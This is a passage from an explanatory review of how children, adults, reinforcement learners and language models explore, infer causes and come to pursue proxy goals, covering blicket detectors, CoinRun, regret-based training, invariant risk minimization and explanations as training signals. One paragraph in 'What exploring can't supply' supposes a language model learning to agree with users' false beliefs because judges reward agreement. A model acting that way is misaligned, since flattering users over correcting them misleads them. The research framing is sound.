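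Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that preschoolers readily inferred a conjunctive rule when their earlier evidence supported one, while adults tended to assume a disjunctive rule. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies found the same difficulty among adults in different cultures. But the adults in those studies only watched evidence an experimenter had chosen. Samiei and colleagues gave 306 adults a similar machine with four objects. A third chose their own tests, a third watched someone else's tests, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's.

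When the rule was conjunctive, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests without seeing their results. The adults' difficulty therefore came partly from having no control over the evidence. The watchers saw the same results as the people they watched but learned less, so the evidence alone doesn't explain the difference. A person who chooses a test may have a clearer idea of what its result would mean.

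Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged 4 and 5 explore such a machine, a virtual detector with three objects. On average, the children lit it in under 25 seconds, then kept exploring for more than two minutes. Those who had seen examples of both kinds of rule tried about 5.4 different combinations, and those who had seen ambiguous examples tried about 3.8. The children didn't choose the same tests as a simulated learner that always picked the most informative one. They repeated combinations and changed the order of the objects, perhaps because they thought order might matter, a possibility the simulation left out.

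### Trained agents and language models

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, trained reinforcement learners on a simplified version of this detector. Each agent tested combinations of objects until it chose to stop and take a quiz, where it gained a point for each object it labelled correctly and lost one for each mistake. There were six possible structures, because any two of the three objects could be the blickets and either kind of rule could apply.

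Agents with memory learned the task when all six structures appeared in training, but no agent did well on structures held out of training. Agents trained on only one type of rule, conjunctive or disjunctive, did not generalize to the other. Even agents trained on two of the three pairs under a rule did poorly on the third. Agents could quickly learn to tell a conjunctive detector from a disjunctive one, but they couldn't work out which objects were blickets.

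Kosoy, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that six structures may be too few for an agent to learn a general method. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to experiment also did poorly when it had seen too few causal graphs. The failures are therefore evidence about agents with narrow training, not about reinforcement learning in general.

Requiring more exploration before each quiz helped a decision transformer, a network that predicts which actions lead to a desired total reward, but made the ordinary reinforcement learners worse. The decision transformer learned from recordings of a random player, which often started the quiz before it had tested much. Trained on those games, the transformer averaged 0.16 points out of 3. When the random player had to explore for five steps before each quiz, the average rose to 2.06, and with 15 steps it reached 2.37.

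Language models at first shared the adults' bias. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues found that language-model agents reliably discovered disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026). Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same task as their adults, and each model chose its own tests. The table shows how often each model identified both the objects and the rule.

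| | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Adults who ran their own tests** | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| **GPT-5** | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| **DeepSeek Reasoner** | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| **o4-mini** | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| **DeepSeek Chat** | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5, the strongest of the six models, showed almost no gap, and newer models have since surpassed GPT-5. In the experiments by Alderete and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved both standard tasks every time without special help. The bias therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models.

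A model may also run tests that can't disprove its current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this confirmation bias by making a model alternate between guessing and testing for 45 turns. On each guessing turn, the model must name the blickets and the rule, so the researchers can check whether its next test is compatible with that guess.

Alderete and colleagues tried to fix failures in a harder case, where the rule changes after a learner has found one that works. In their task, A and B together lit the detector several times. Then the rule changed without warning, and lighting it took C, D and E together. Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer in 70% of 50 runs. The first fix was instructions that divided the investigation into four phases, from testing single objects to verifying the answer. The second added monitoring by another model, which checked for signs such as a trusted rule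 that had stopped working.

With the instructions alone, the agent was better at finding the new rule once it had seen the detector respond under it (94% against 73%). But overall accuracy was 68%, because in 28% of runs the agent answered just after the rule changed, before it could see any sign of the change. The monitors reduced these early answers to 6% of runs and raised overall accuracy to 90%. Neither repair clearly helped when the detector was unreliable or when the order of the objects mattered. The designers also wrote the monitors to look for specific kinds of surprise, including a change of rule, so the agent didn't have to think of that possibility itself.

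### Random, novel or informative

An agent can explore by acting at random some of the time. This may be enough when a distinguishing case is a step or two away, as in the three-object detector. It rarely works when the agent must perform a long sequence of actions to reach one. If an agent has four possible moves at each step, the chance of making ten particular moves in a row at random is about one in a million.

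A novelty bonus is extra reward for visiting unfamiliar situations, though some versions reward surprising ones instead. It makes an agent explore more of its environment, which helps if the agent later has to find something. In *Exploring exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and Chan (2020) let 4- and 5-year-olds explore a virtual maze for three minutes before looking for a gummy sweet. The children who explored most saw about 71% of the maze, while those who explored least saw about 22%. Children who had explored more tended to find the sweet in fewer steps.

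But an agent can see a new situation and learn nothing about what earns the reward. The layouts of CoinRun's training levels vary, so a novelty bonus could keep rewarding an agent for seeing new ones while the coin stayed at the end of every level. Some bonuses also draw agents to random noise. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, call this the "noisy TV" problem, because static on a screen is always new and never becomes predictable.

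A third approach is to choose actions with a high expected information gain, meaning those likely to tell competing hypotheses apart. Cook and colleagues applied this measure to children's tests of beads. After her first three meals, the forager has two rules left: either all red mushrooms are bad, or only red spotted ones are. If she thinks the rules are equally likely, eating a plain red mushroom has an expected gain of 1 bit. Eating a brown mushroom has a gain of 0, even if its size or shape is new to her, as long as it is safe under both rules.

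The gain depends on what the learner already believes. If the forager is 90% sure that all red mushrooms are bad, the expected gain from eating a red plain one falls to 0.47 bits. If her overhypothesis allows only one-feature rules, she has no uncertainty left and the gain is 0. She would then stay in the trap if she explored only for information, but random exploration could get her out, since she might eat a red plain mushroom by chance.

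Liquin and Gopnik leave open how much of the children's exploration was random and how much was directed at something they were unsure about. The children tried non-zaffs less and less as the game went on, so their exploration wasn't entirely random. But sometimes acting against its best guess helps a learner in a trap, even if it hasn't thought of the right alternative.

### Controllability as a motive

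Yiu and colleagues consider another motive for exploring, called empowerment, which is to seek situations where different actions reliably have different results. It can be measured as the mutual information between actions and outcomes,

H(outcome) − H(outcome | action).

They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. One always produced the same size. Another had small, medium and large slots that each produced a star of the matching size. The third produced a random size whichever slot was used. If a player uses the three slots equally often, the values in bits are:

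| | Variety of outcomes | Uncertainty once the slot is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same size every time** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Size matches the slot** | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| **Random size** | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

When Yiu and colleagues added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the new slot on the matching machine. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the matching one. In a second study, each machine let players control either size or brightness, while the other property varied at random. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73% of the 66 children and 80% of the 60 adults chose the machine that controlled size.

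These results show that people notice what they can control and ignore variation that they can't. The results are weaker evidence that people seek control for its own sake, because control was useful for the tasks. When children were asked which machine they wanted to keep for play, they chose each of the three about equally often. But Yiu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which infants kept performing an action that moved a mobile even when they barely looked at it any more. That fits a motive for control better than a wish to see the mobile move.

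Such a motive could give an agent a reason to pull a lever that moved the coin in CoinRun, even if pulling it earned nothing. But moving the coin wouldn't by itself show that the coin earns the reward. The agent would still have to go to the coin or to the end of the level and see whether it got the reward.

### What exploring can't supply

Exploration can push a learner toward a proxy if the reward is wrong in cases where the proxy and the intended goal differ. Suppose a language model sometimes corrects mistaken users and sometimes agrees with them, and its human judges usually prefer agreement. The more often it tries both, the more evidence it gets that agreement earns a higher reward. A model that never tried agreeing with a false belief might stay honest for longer.

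The learner also has to be able to reach a case that distinguishes the proxy from the real cause of the reward. Liquin and Gopnik's players could put any of the four kinds of block on the machine, and the forager can pick a red plain mushroom. The ordinary CoinRun levels contain no such case, so exploring them more gives an agent an expected information gain of 0 about what earns the reward.

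## Does breaking the correlation in training produce the intended goal?

A designer can add distinguishing cases to CoinRun by changing the program that builds the levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of the levels made the agents much less likely to run past it, and moving it in more levels helped further.

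### How rare is too rare?

Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always heads for the end loses at most 10 points on each of those levels, or 0.1 points averaged over all training levels. If the agent also falls into a pit in one level in 50, learning to jump better would gain it 0.2 points. Training can therefore raise the average return more by improving the agent's jumping than by correcting its goal. But if the coin were always away from the end, the agent could lose nearly all its reward.

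In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalize this argument as a theorem. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

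Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after training. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. In practice, training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and later falls short of the best average return by more than β × C.

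The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows that training can produce the wrong goal, not how likely that is. But it covers training with some distinguishing cases, which the lemma doesn't.

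### Training for the worst case

A designer can avoid this problem by judging a policy on the levels where it does worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the policy π that minimizes

max G(π; Λ),

where G is the policy's average regret and the maximum runs over every possible mix of levels Λ. An agent that ignores the coin has an average regret of only 0.1 points in the example above, but its worst-case regret is close to 10.

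They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any later mix of the same levels. If a policy can see which level it is in, it can in principle be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of them. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it.

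Judging a policy by its lowest return instead of its highest regret doesn't work, because walls surround the cheese in some mazes and every policy earns 0 there. When the researchers trained agents on the levels with the lowest returns, in most runs about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable, and the agents didn't even learn to solve ordinary mazes. Selecting for regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable maze has a regret of 0, since no policy could have done better.

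In practice, a program called the adversary searches for levels with high regret. In prioritized level replay, the simpler of the two methods the researchers tested, the adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly generates new levels, runs the agent through them without training it, and estimates the regret on each. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the store, and the agent trains only on those. If 1% of new levels are distinguishing, they come to fill much more than 1% of the store, because they have unusually high regret while the agent ignores the cheese.

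The other method, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels and keeps the altered versions that have high regret. Once it has found one distinguishing level, it can produce many similar ones.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Game | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
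|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheese in the Corner** | Go to the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| **Cheese on a Dish** | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| **Keys and Chests** | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on the ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they went capably to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the game.

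Both regret-based methods did better in the two cheese games. In Cheese in the Corner, their agents went to the cheese when only 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. ACCEL did best with exact regret values. It then worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, although training took about twice as long as ordinary training.

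The share of distinguishing levels that training needs depends on details of the game. In Cheese on a Dish, the network received the dish's position in six separate input grids and the cheese's position in only one. When the researchers gave each object one grid, even ordinary training was fairly successful with very few distinguishing levels. Adding grids for the dish made ordinary training fail much more often. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be used to predict what share another task needs, and Langosco and colleagues didn't test a smaller share in CoinRun.

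Longer training can partly make up for a shortage of distinguishing levels. When 0.1% of levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The timing of the distinguishing levels may matter too. Brown and Young found that when an agent's two successive targets shared a feature, reversing their order could greatly change its final preferences. A designer who adds distinguishing levels late may therefore have to undo an established preference. But the second-stage mazes in that analysis contained only the new target, so an agent was not penalized for still preferring the old one. Levels that make the agent choose between the goal and the proxy would penalize the old preference, so they should remove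 it more effectively.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

To calculate regret exactly, one must know the best possible return on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute this for their small mazes, in Keys and Chests by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection. For most tasks no such calculation exists, so they also tested a practical estimate:

estimated regret = highest return the agent has ever earned on this level − its current average return.

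This works well enough when an agent can reach the best return by chance. A mouse on its way to the corner may run into the cheese, and the record for that maze then shows the return the mouse usually misses. But in Keys and Chests, an agent is unlikely to collect the three chests quickly by chance.

Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.8, but the agent usually earns 2.0 because it gathers spare keys first. Its true regret is 0.8. If it has never earned more than 2.1 there, the estimated regret is only 0.1, and the adversary will choose an ordinary level where the agent's returns vary more. The agent's wrong goal therefore makes the adversary less likely to choose levels that would reveal it.

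This estimate made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The adversary no longer favoured distinguishing levels, and ACCEL seems to have made the bias worse by multiplying the levels it selected. ACCEL worked well with the exact calculation.

The adversary also can't select a kind of level that it never encounters. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but couldn't separate the cheese from the corner, so it failed when the level generator produced no distinguishing levels. It succeeded from the same starting point only when the researchers let it move the cheese anywhere.

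### Looking for the link that never changes

Statisticians also use variation to judge whether a link is causal. A causal link should stay the same when other things change, while a link that depends on circumstances may grow stronger or weaker. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network may learn to recognize the landscape. But if 80% of the cows are on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the difference suggests that grass isn't what makes an animal a cow. Engineers usually mix the photographs together, which hides this difference.

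They also give a numerical example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The table shows the weights that best predict Y in two environments.

| Features used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁ alone** | 1 | 1 |
| **X₂ alone** | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| **X₁ and X₂ together** | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

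The most accurate predictions in these environments rely mainly on X₂. But X₂ is an effect of Y, so those predictions would be badly wrong if an intervention set X₂ to a million. Only the weight for X₁ used alone stays the same across environments, and predictions based on it still hold after the intervention.

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues published in 2016, searches for such stable links. For each set of variables it tries, it fits a separate prediction rule in each environment, and it looks for a set whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, the method doesn't suit this example because the size of the noise in Y changes between environments. It also needs meaningful variables to choose from, whereas an image provides only pixels, and the number of sets to try grows exponentially with the number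 of variables.

Invariant risk minimization instead trains a network to find the features. The network has a part Φ that turns the input into features and a part w that predicts the answer from them. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, training should

minimize Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over all training environments, subject to w being the best possible predictor from Φ in each of them.

As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes, it isn't enough for w to be best for the combined data. If Φ kept only the landscape, the best guess about an animal on grass would differ between the two countries, so no single w would satisfy the condition. This problem is hard to solve exactly. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and add a penalty for each environment,

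λ × (slope of Rₑ as w changes from 1)²,

which is zero when scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error there.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested its method by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. The digit's colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with invariant risk minimization was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that never saw the colours was 73.0% accurate in the test.

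More data of the same kind would not have helped the ordinary network, because colour was the better predictor in training. In CoinRun the coin predicts the reward perfectly, so ordinary training can find it if there are enough levels that distinguish it from the proxy. Methods based on invariance can help more when the link between the intended goal and the reward is noisy, as it is when people give the scores.

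However, invariance still requires cases that distinguish the goal from the proxy. Suppose the coin is always at the end in one set of CoinRun levels and is there 90% of the time in another. Reaching the end earns the reward every time in the first set and about 90% of the time in the second, while reaching the coin always earns it. If the coin is at the end of every level in both sets, both the coin and the end are consistently linked to reward, and the method provides no basis for preferring one. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest applying their idea to reinforcement learning, but their experiments cover only prediction.

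### Where invariance fails

Two environments were enough for the coloured digits, but two aren't always enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that in a linear setting, the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of misleading features. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses only misleading features can have a lower training error than the best one that ignores them. When the relationships aren't linear, the method can fail unless the training environments roughly cover the conditions the network will face later. A network may behave almost exactly like the right predictor in training, then rely on the misleading features when conditions change enough.

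*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that even the best predictor that is invariant across training environments can do badly in new ones. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped propose invariant risk minimization, found that methods for generalizing to new environments hardly did better than ordinary training on other image data.

The designer must also know which example came from which environment. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, an earlier method that infers the grouping from additional information about each example. With ZIN, the designer doesn't have to label the environments, but the examples must still come from environments that differ in the right way.

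### Distinguishing cases without a reward

Sometimes a designer can show an agent new situations but can't score what it does there. For such cases, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) have the agent keep more than one hypothesis about the reward. After ordinary training in *CoinRun*, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, for 50 steps each, without receiving any reward information. An algorithm then produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each and chose the intended one.

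The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. On 50,000 test levels, it got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 59.13% for an ordinary agent and 55.50% for a simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right. When no person chose between the two candidate rewards, an agent that maximized their average got the coin 65.42% of the time. Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can often get the coin and then go on to the end of the level, but it would help less if the goals conflicted.

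A person can choose between two hypotheses with one answer, and could choose among eight with three yes-or-no answers, but the correct hypothesis has to be on the list. Armstrong and colleagues work with the company Aligned AI, whose algorithm is proprietary, so readers can't tell from the paper how it would find candidate hypotheses in a more complex game. They also don't report how often an agent trained on the true reward would get the coin in the same levels, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining 28% comes from a wrong goal.

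### Asking for help

An agent could also stop in an unfamiliar situation and let an expert take over. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that had learned to head for the end of the level. When it asked for help, the expert, another agent trained with coins in random places, chose its next action.

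An agent that asked for help when it was unsure which action to take always got more coins than one that never asked. But it seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and usually asked after reaching the far wall and finding nothing there. Asking at random moments, equally often overall, worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came before the agent had passed the coin. Asking when a program detected unusual patterns in the agent's internal activity worked only about as well as asking at random.

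To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the game's picture asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal activity asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. The coin did seem to influence Langosco and colleagues' agents slightly, so the network may still represent it weakly, but apparently too weakly for the controller to ask at the right times.

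The difficulty extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, on 19 tasks that included video games and a simulated robot arm. No method was best on more than 3 tasks, and asking at random beat more elaborate methods on several. On 10 tasks, a controller trained directly on the test situations did substantially better, so there was considerable room for improvement.

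These tests measured performance in unfamiliar situations generally, not just failures caused by a wrong goal. Still, they suggest that a learner's uncertainty about its next move is a poor indicator of whether its goal is right, since an agent that confidently heads for the wall has no reason to become uncertain when it reaches the coin.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model can supply knowledge that the agent lacks, such as why a maze contains cheese. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise the mouse agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The mouse trained with the cheese in a region around the upper right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers showed GPT-4 some of the mouse's paths and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4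 pointed out that the mouse couldn't tell the cheese from its location.

At GPT-4's suggestion, the researchers placed the cheese anywhere in the maze and recorded 158 more paths. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of them, each in both orders because it slightly favoured whichever path came second. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and used its scores in place of the game's reward for the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes.

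The researchers tried ten region sizes. The feedback improved the mouse's performance in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere for seven sizes and made no difference for the other three. The largest gain came at size 4. At size 1 the cheese was always in the corner, so both goals led to the same paths and the feedback didn't help.

GPT-4 didn't have to be good at solving mazes to judge paths through them. It solved only 10% of the mazes but correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time. Newer models are far more capable and would presumably judge better. But Nait El Barj and Sautory told GPT-4 in the prompt that the goal was the cheese, so the intended goal still came from people.

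### What the designer has to supply

Several of these methods work even if nobody has identified the proxy. Langosco and colleagues could scatter coins without knowing whether their agent was following a wall or a direction, and a regret-based adversary can find a proxy that nobody has thought of. But the designer must be able to produce situations in which the goal and the proxy diverge. This is easy when the coin's position is a setting in a program, but harder when the proxy is an evaluator's approval, because approval and the goal diverge only where the evaluator is wrong.

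For training to produce the intended goal, the reward must also be correct in the unusual situations that break the correlation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those situations.

Searching for high regret could amplify such an error. Suppose a reward function is wrong on one level in 1,000, where it gives 10 points for reaching the end and nothing for the coin. An agent that correctly goes for the coin has a regret of 10 on that level, as measured by the faulty reward. The adversary would keep the level in its store and train the agent on it repeatedly, whereas ordinary training would show it only once in 1,000 levels.

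## Can explanations fix a goal that the reward leaves open?

Suppose someone tells a beginner at CoinRun that the points come from touching the coin. The beginner could not have learned this from any number of ordinary levels, and would otherwise have needed levels where the coin had been moved. The explanation helps because it adds knowledge from outside the training data.

### One example and a proof

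Researchers in the 1980s built learning programs around this idea. Most learning programs of the time looked for what many examples had in common. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a method that can learn a general rule from one example. The program uses rules it already has to prove that the example is an instance of the concept being learned. It then keeps only the features that the proof used.

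In one of their examples, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with the definition that stacking x on y is safe if y isn't fragile or x is lighter than y, and with a single case of a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. The program's "domain theory" consists of the rules that weight is volume times density, that an object with a smaller weight is lighter, and that an end table weighs 5 by default. The final rule may use only features that are easy to check, such as volume or colour.

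The proof is short. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter than the table and the stack is safe. The program then works backwards from the conclusion. At each step it asks what would have to be true of any two objects for that step to hold, and it arrives at this rule:

If volume(x) × density(x) < 5 and y is an end table, then it is safe to stack x on y.

The colours are gone because no step of the proof used them. A program that only compared examples for similarities could equally have learned that red things go on blue things. It would also have had to test a huge number of simpler features before multiplying volume by density.

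The new rule is only as reliable as the theory behind it. If this end table weighs 3, the rule will still allow a box that weighs 4 to be stacked on it, and the proof will look as sound as before. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks lack such a strong theory. Nobody can prove from economic theory why a certain share price doubled. The rules of chess imply which opening moves are good, but nobody can work through the proof. Even the stacking theory can contradict itself, since an end table's volume and density may give a weight other than the 5 that the theory assumes.

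DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, give an example of a theory that is nearly right. An earlier program had learned what a cup is, partly by analogy with a suitcase, which people can lift because it is light and has a handle. By that theory, a cup with a suitcase handle across the top is a good cup, but the hand holding it would get in the way of drinking. DeJong and Mooney suggest that after such a failure, a learner should search its proof for the step that caused it. Mooney's group later worked on refining faulty theories, according to the UT Austin AI Lab's *Publications* page.

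A program of this kind could learn CoinRun's intended goal from one ordinary level if its theory included the rule that touching the coin gives 10 points. If the rule were instead that reaching the end gives 10 points, the program would prove that it should run to the end. Both proofs fit the level, so the theory determines which goal the program learns, and someone has to get the theory right.

### What explaining does for children

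People can learn by explaining things to themselves, even without being told whether the explanation is correct. *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood* (Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues, 2017) describes two earlier experiments on this. In 2014, Legare and Lombrozo gave children aged 3 to 6 a toy with interconnected gears. Children who explained how it worked learned more than other children about features that mattered to the mechanism, such as the shapes of the gears, but no more about the gears' colours. Also in 2014, Walker, Lombrozo, Legare and Gopnik asked children aged 3 to 5 to explain why certain blocks made a machine work. Explaining made them pay more attention to what was inside the blocks and what kind of block each one was.

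Both results suggest that explaining steers children towards causes. The 2017 experiments tested what happens when two possible causes compete. In each of three studies, 5-year-olds saw eight blocks placed on a machine, and four of the blocks made it play music. After each block, half the children explained why the machine had or hadn't played, and half just reported what had happened. The children then answered two questions to which the two possible rules gave different answers. The table shows the average number of answers, out of two, that followed the colour rule, which fitted all eight blocks.

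| | Competing rule | Children who explained | Children who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | Another colour, which fitted 6 of the 8 blocks | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| **Study 2** | Size, which fitted all 8 blocks | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| **Study 3** | Size, which fitted 6 of the 8 blocks | 1.22 | 1.78 |

In the first study, explaining helped because it made children favour the rule that fitted more of the evidence. In the second, colour and size were perfectly confounded, like the coin and the end of the level, and explaining moved the children towards size. Children seem to expect big, heavy things to set off a machine. A third of those who explained in the first study mentioned weight, although weight didn't distinguish the blocks that worked from the others. In the third study, the evidence favoured colour, and explaining made the children less likely to follow that evidence.

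Walker and colleagues think that explaining makes a child look for the rule that accounts for the most evidence, both from past experience and from the blocks on the table. This is often sensible, but self-explanation adds no new information about a confounded case, so it can help there only if the child's earlier beliefs happen to be right. In these studies, an experimenter with a hidden remote control decided which blocks worked, so size was no more the real cause than colour.

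Explaining can also protect a false belief. In *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning*, Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues (2012) showed children a lopsided block balanced on a post and held in place by a magnet. Some children believed that blocks balance at the middle, and others believed correctly that the weight on each side matters. The children mentioned the magnet more when the block's position contradicted their belief, although the magnet explained the balance equally well in every case. Children changed their predictions about where blocks would balance only when they couldn't appeal to a magnet.

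Explaining can mislead adults in a similar way when a pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, asked 240 adults to learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezzes". Each vehicle had a different colour, so people could succeed by memorizing the colours. One type also suited cold climates and the other hot ones. This pattern fitted all ten vehicles for some people and had two exceptions for others. When there were exceptions, 52% of the people who explained each vehicle's category never got all ten right in 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. In a second experiment, 164 adults had to learn which people gave to charity. Explaining again led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions, and the extra errors on the exceptions persisted to the last round.

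A pattern with two exceptions in ten is much like a proxy that fails in a few training levels. The exceptions are the cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, but a learner who wants one tidy explanation tends to discount them. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm and may have helped slightly.

These learners produced their own explanations. A teacher's explanation can add information, but Liquin and Lombrozo (2020), in *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood*, review evidence that direct teaching makes preschoolers explore less and learn less about whatever the teacher didn't mention. Preschoolers may also not test a surprising claim if it comes from someone reliable. When a knowledgeable teacher asks a question instead, children play with a new toy for longer and discover more of what it does. So a child who is told the goal may be less likely to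 find out if the teacher is wrong.

### Agents that learn to predict explanations

A network trained from scratch has no prior beliefs it can use to explain things to itself, so someone has to supply the explanations. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) gave explanations to agents that were rewarded for picking the odd one out of four objects in a room, such as the only green object or the only triangle.

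During training, a program also produced sentences that described the object in front of the agent or explained why the agent's choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences as a side task while it learned to earn the reward, and never received them as input. Its network had one shared part that processed the picture and remembered past steps, with separate outputs for choosing moves and writing sentences. Predicting that an object is "uniquely square" requires the shared part to identify which object has a unique shape, and the output that chooses moves can then use that information. There were no explanations during testing.

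Agents that predicted explanations as a side task solved the ordinary task more than 90% of the time, in both a flat and a three-dimensional room. Without explanations, agents in the flat room learned only part of the task, and those in the three-dimensional room did little better than chance. Predicting sentences unrelated to what the agent was doing didn't help, and neither did giving the agent the explanations as input.

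Lampinen and colleagues then confounded the features. In training, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn every reward by following any one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents without explanations tended to go by colour, the easiest feature for the network. Agents that had learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature followed that feature more than 85% of the time, whether it was colour, shape or texture.

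The reward was the same for all these agents, so the explanations must have determined which goal they learned. Nothing indicated to the agents that the feature in the sentences earned the reward. The side task likely had this effect by making that feature more available to the network.

Lampinen and colleagues point out in a footnote that the training data did vary in one useful way. The odd object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, but the particular colours, shapes and textures changed between episodes. It might be a red square in one episode and a green square in another, so an agent could learn that the word "square" goes with a shape and not a colour.

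CoinRun has less of this variation. Suppose an agent had to predict the sentence "you scored because you touched the coin". The sentence would be true in every training level, but the agent would always be beside the end wall when it appeared. The network could therefore learn to produce the sentence at the sight of the wall without ever representing the coin. A designer could teach the network what "coin" means by showing it coins and walls separately, perhaps in captioned pictures. That is easier than having the agent play levels with the coin elsewhere and rewarding it in them. It is uncertain whether this would be enough to change the agent's goal.

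### Explanations that teach an agent to experiment

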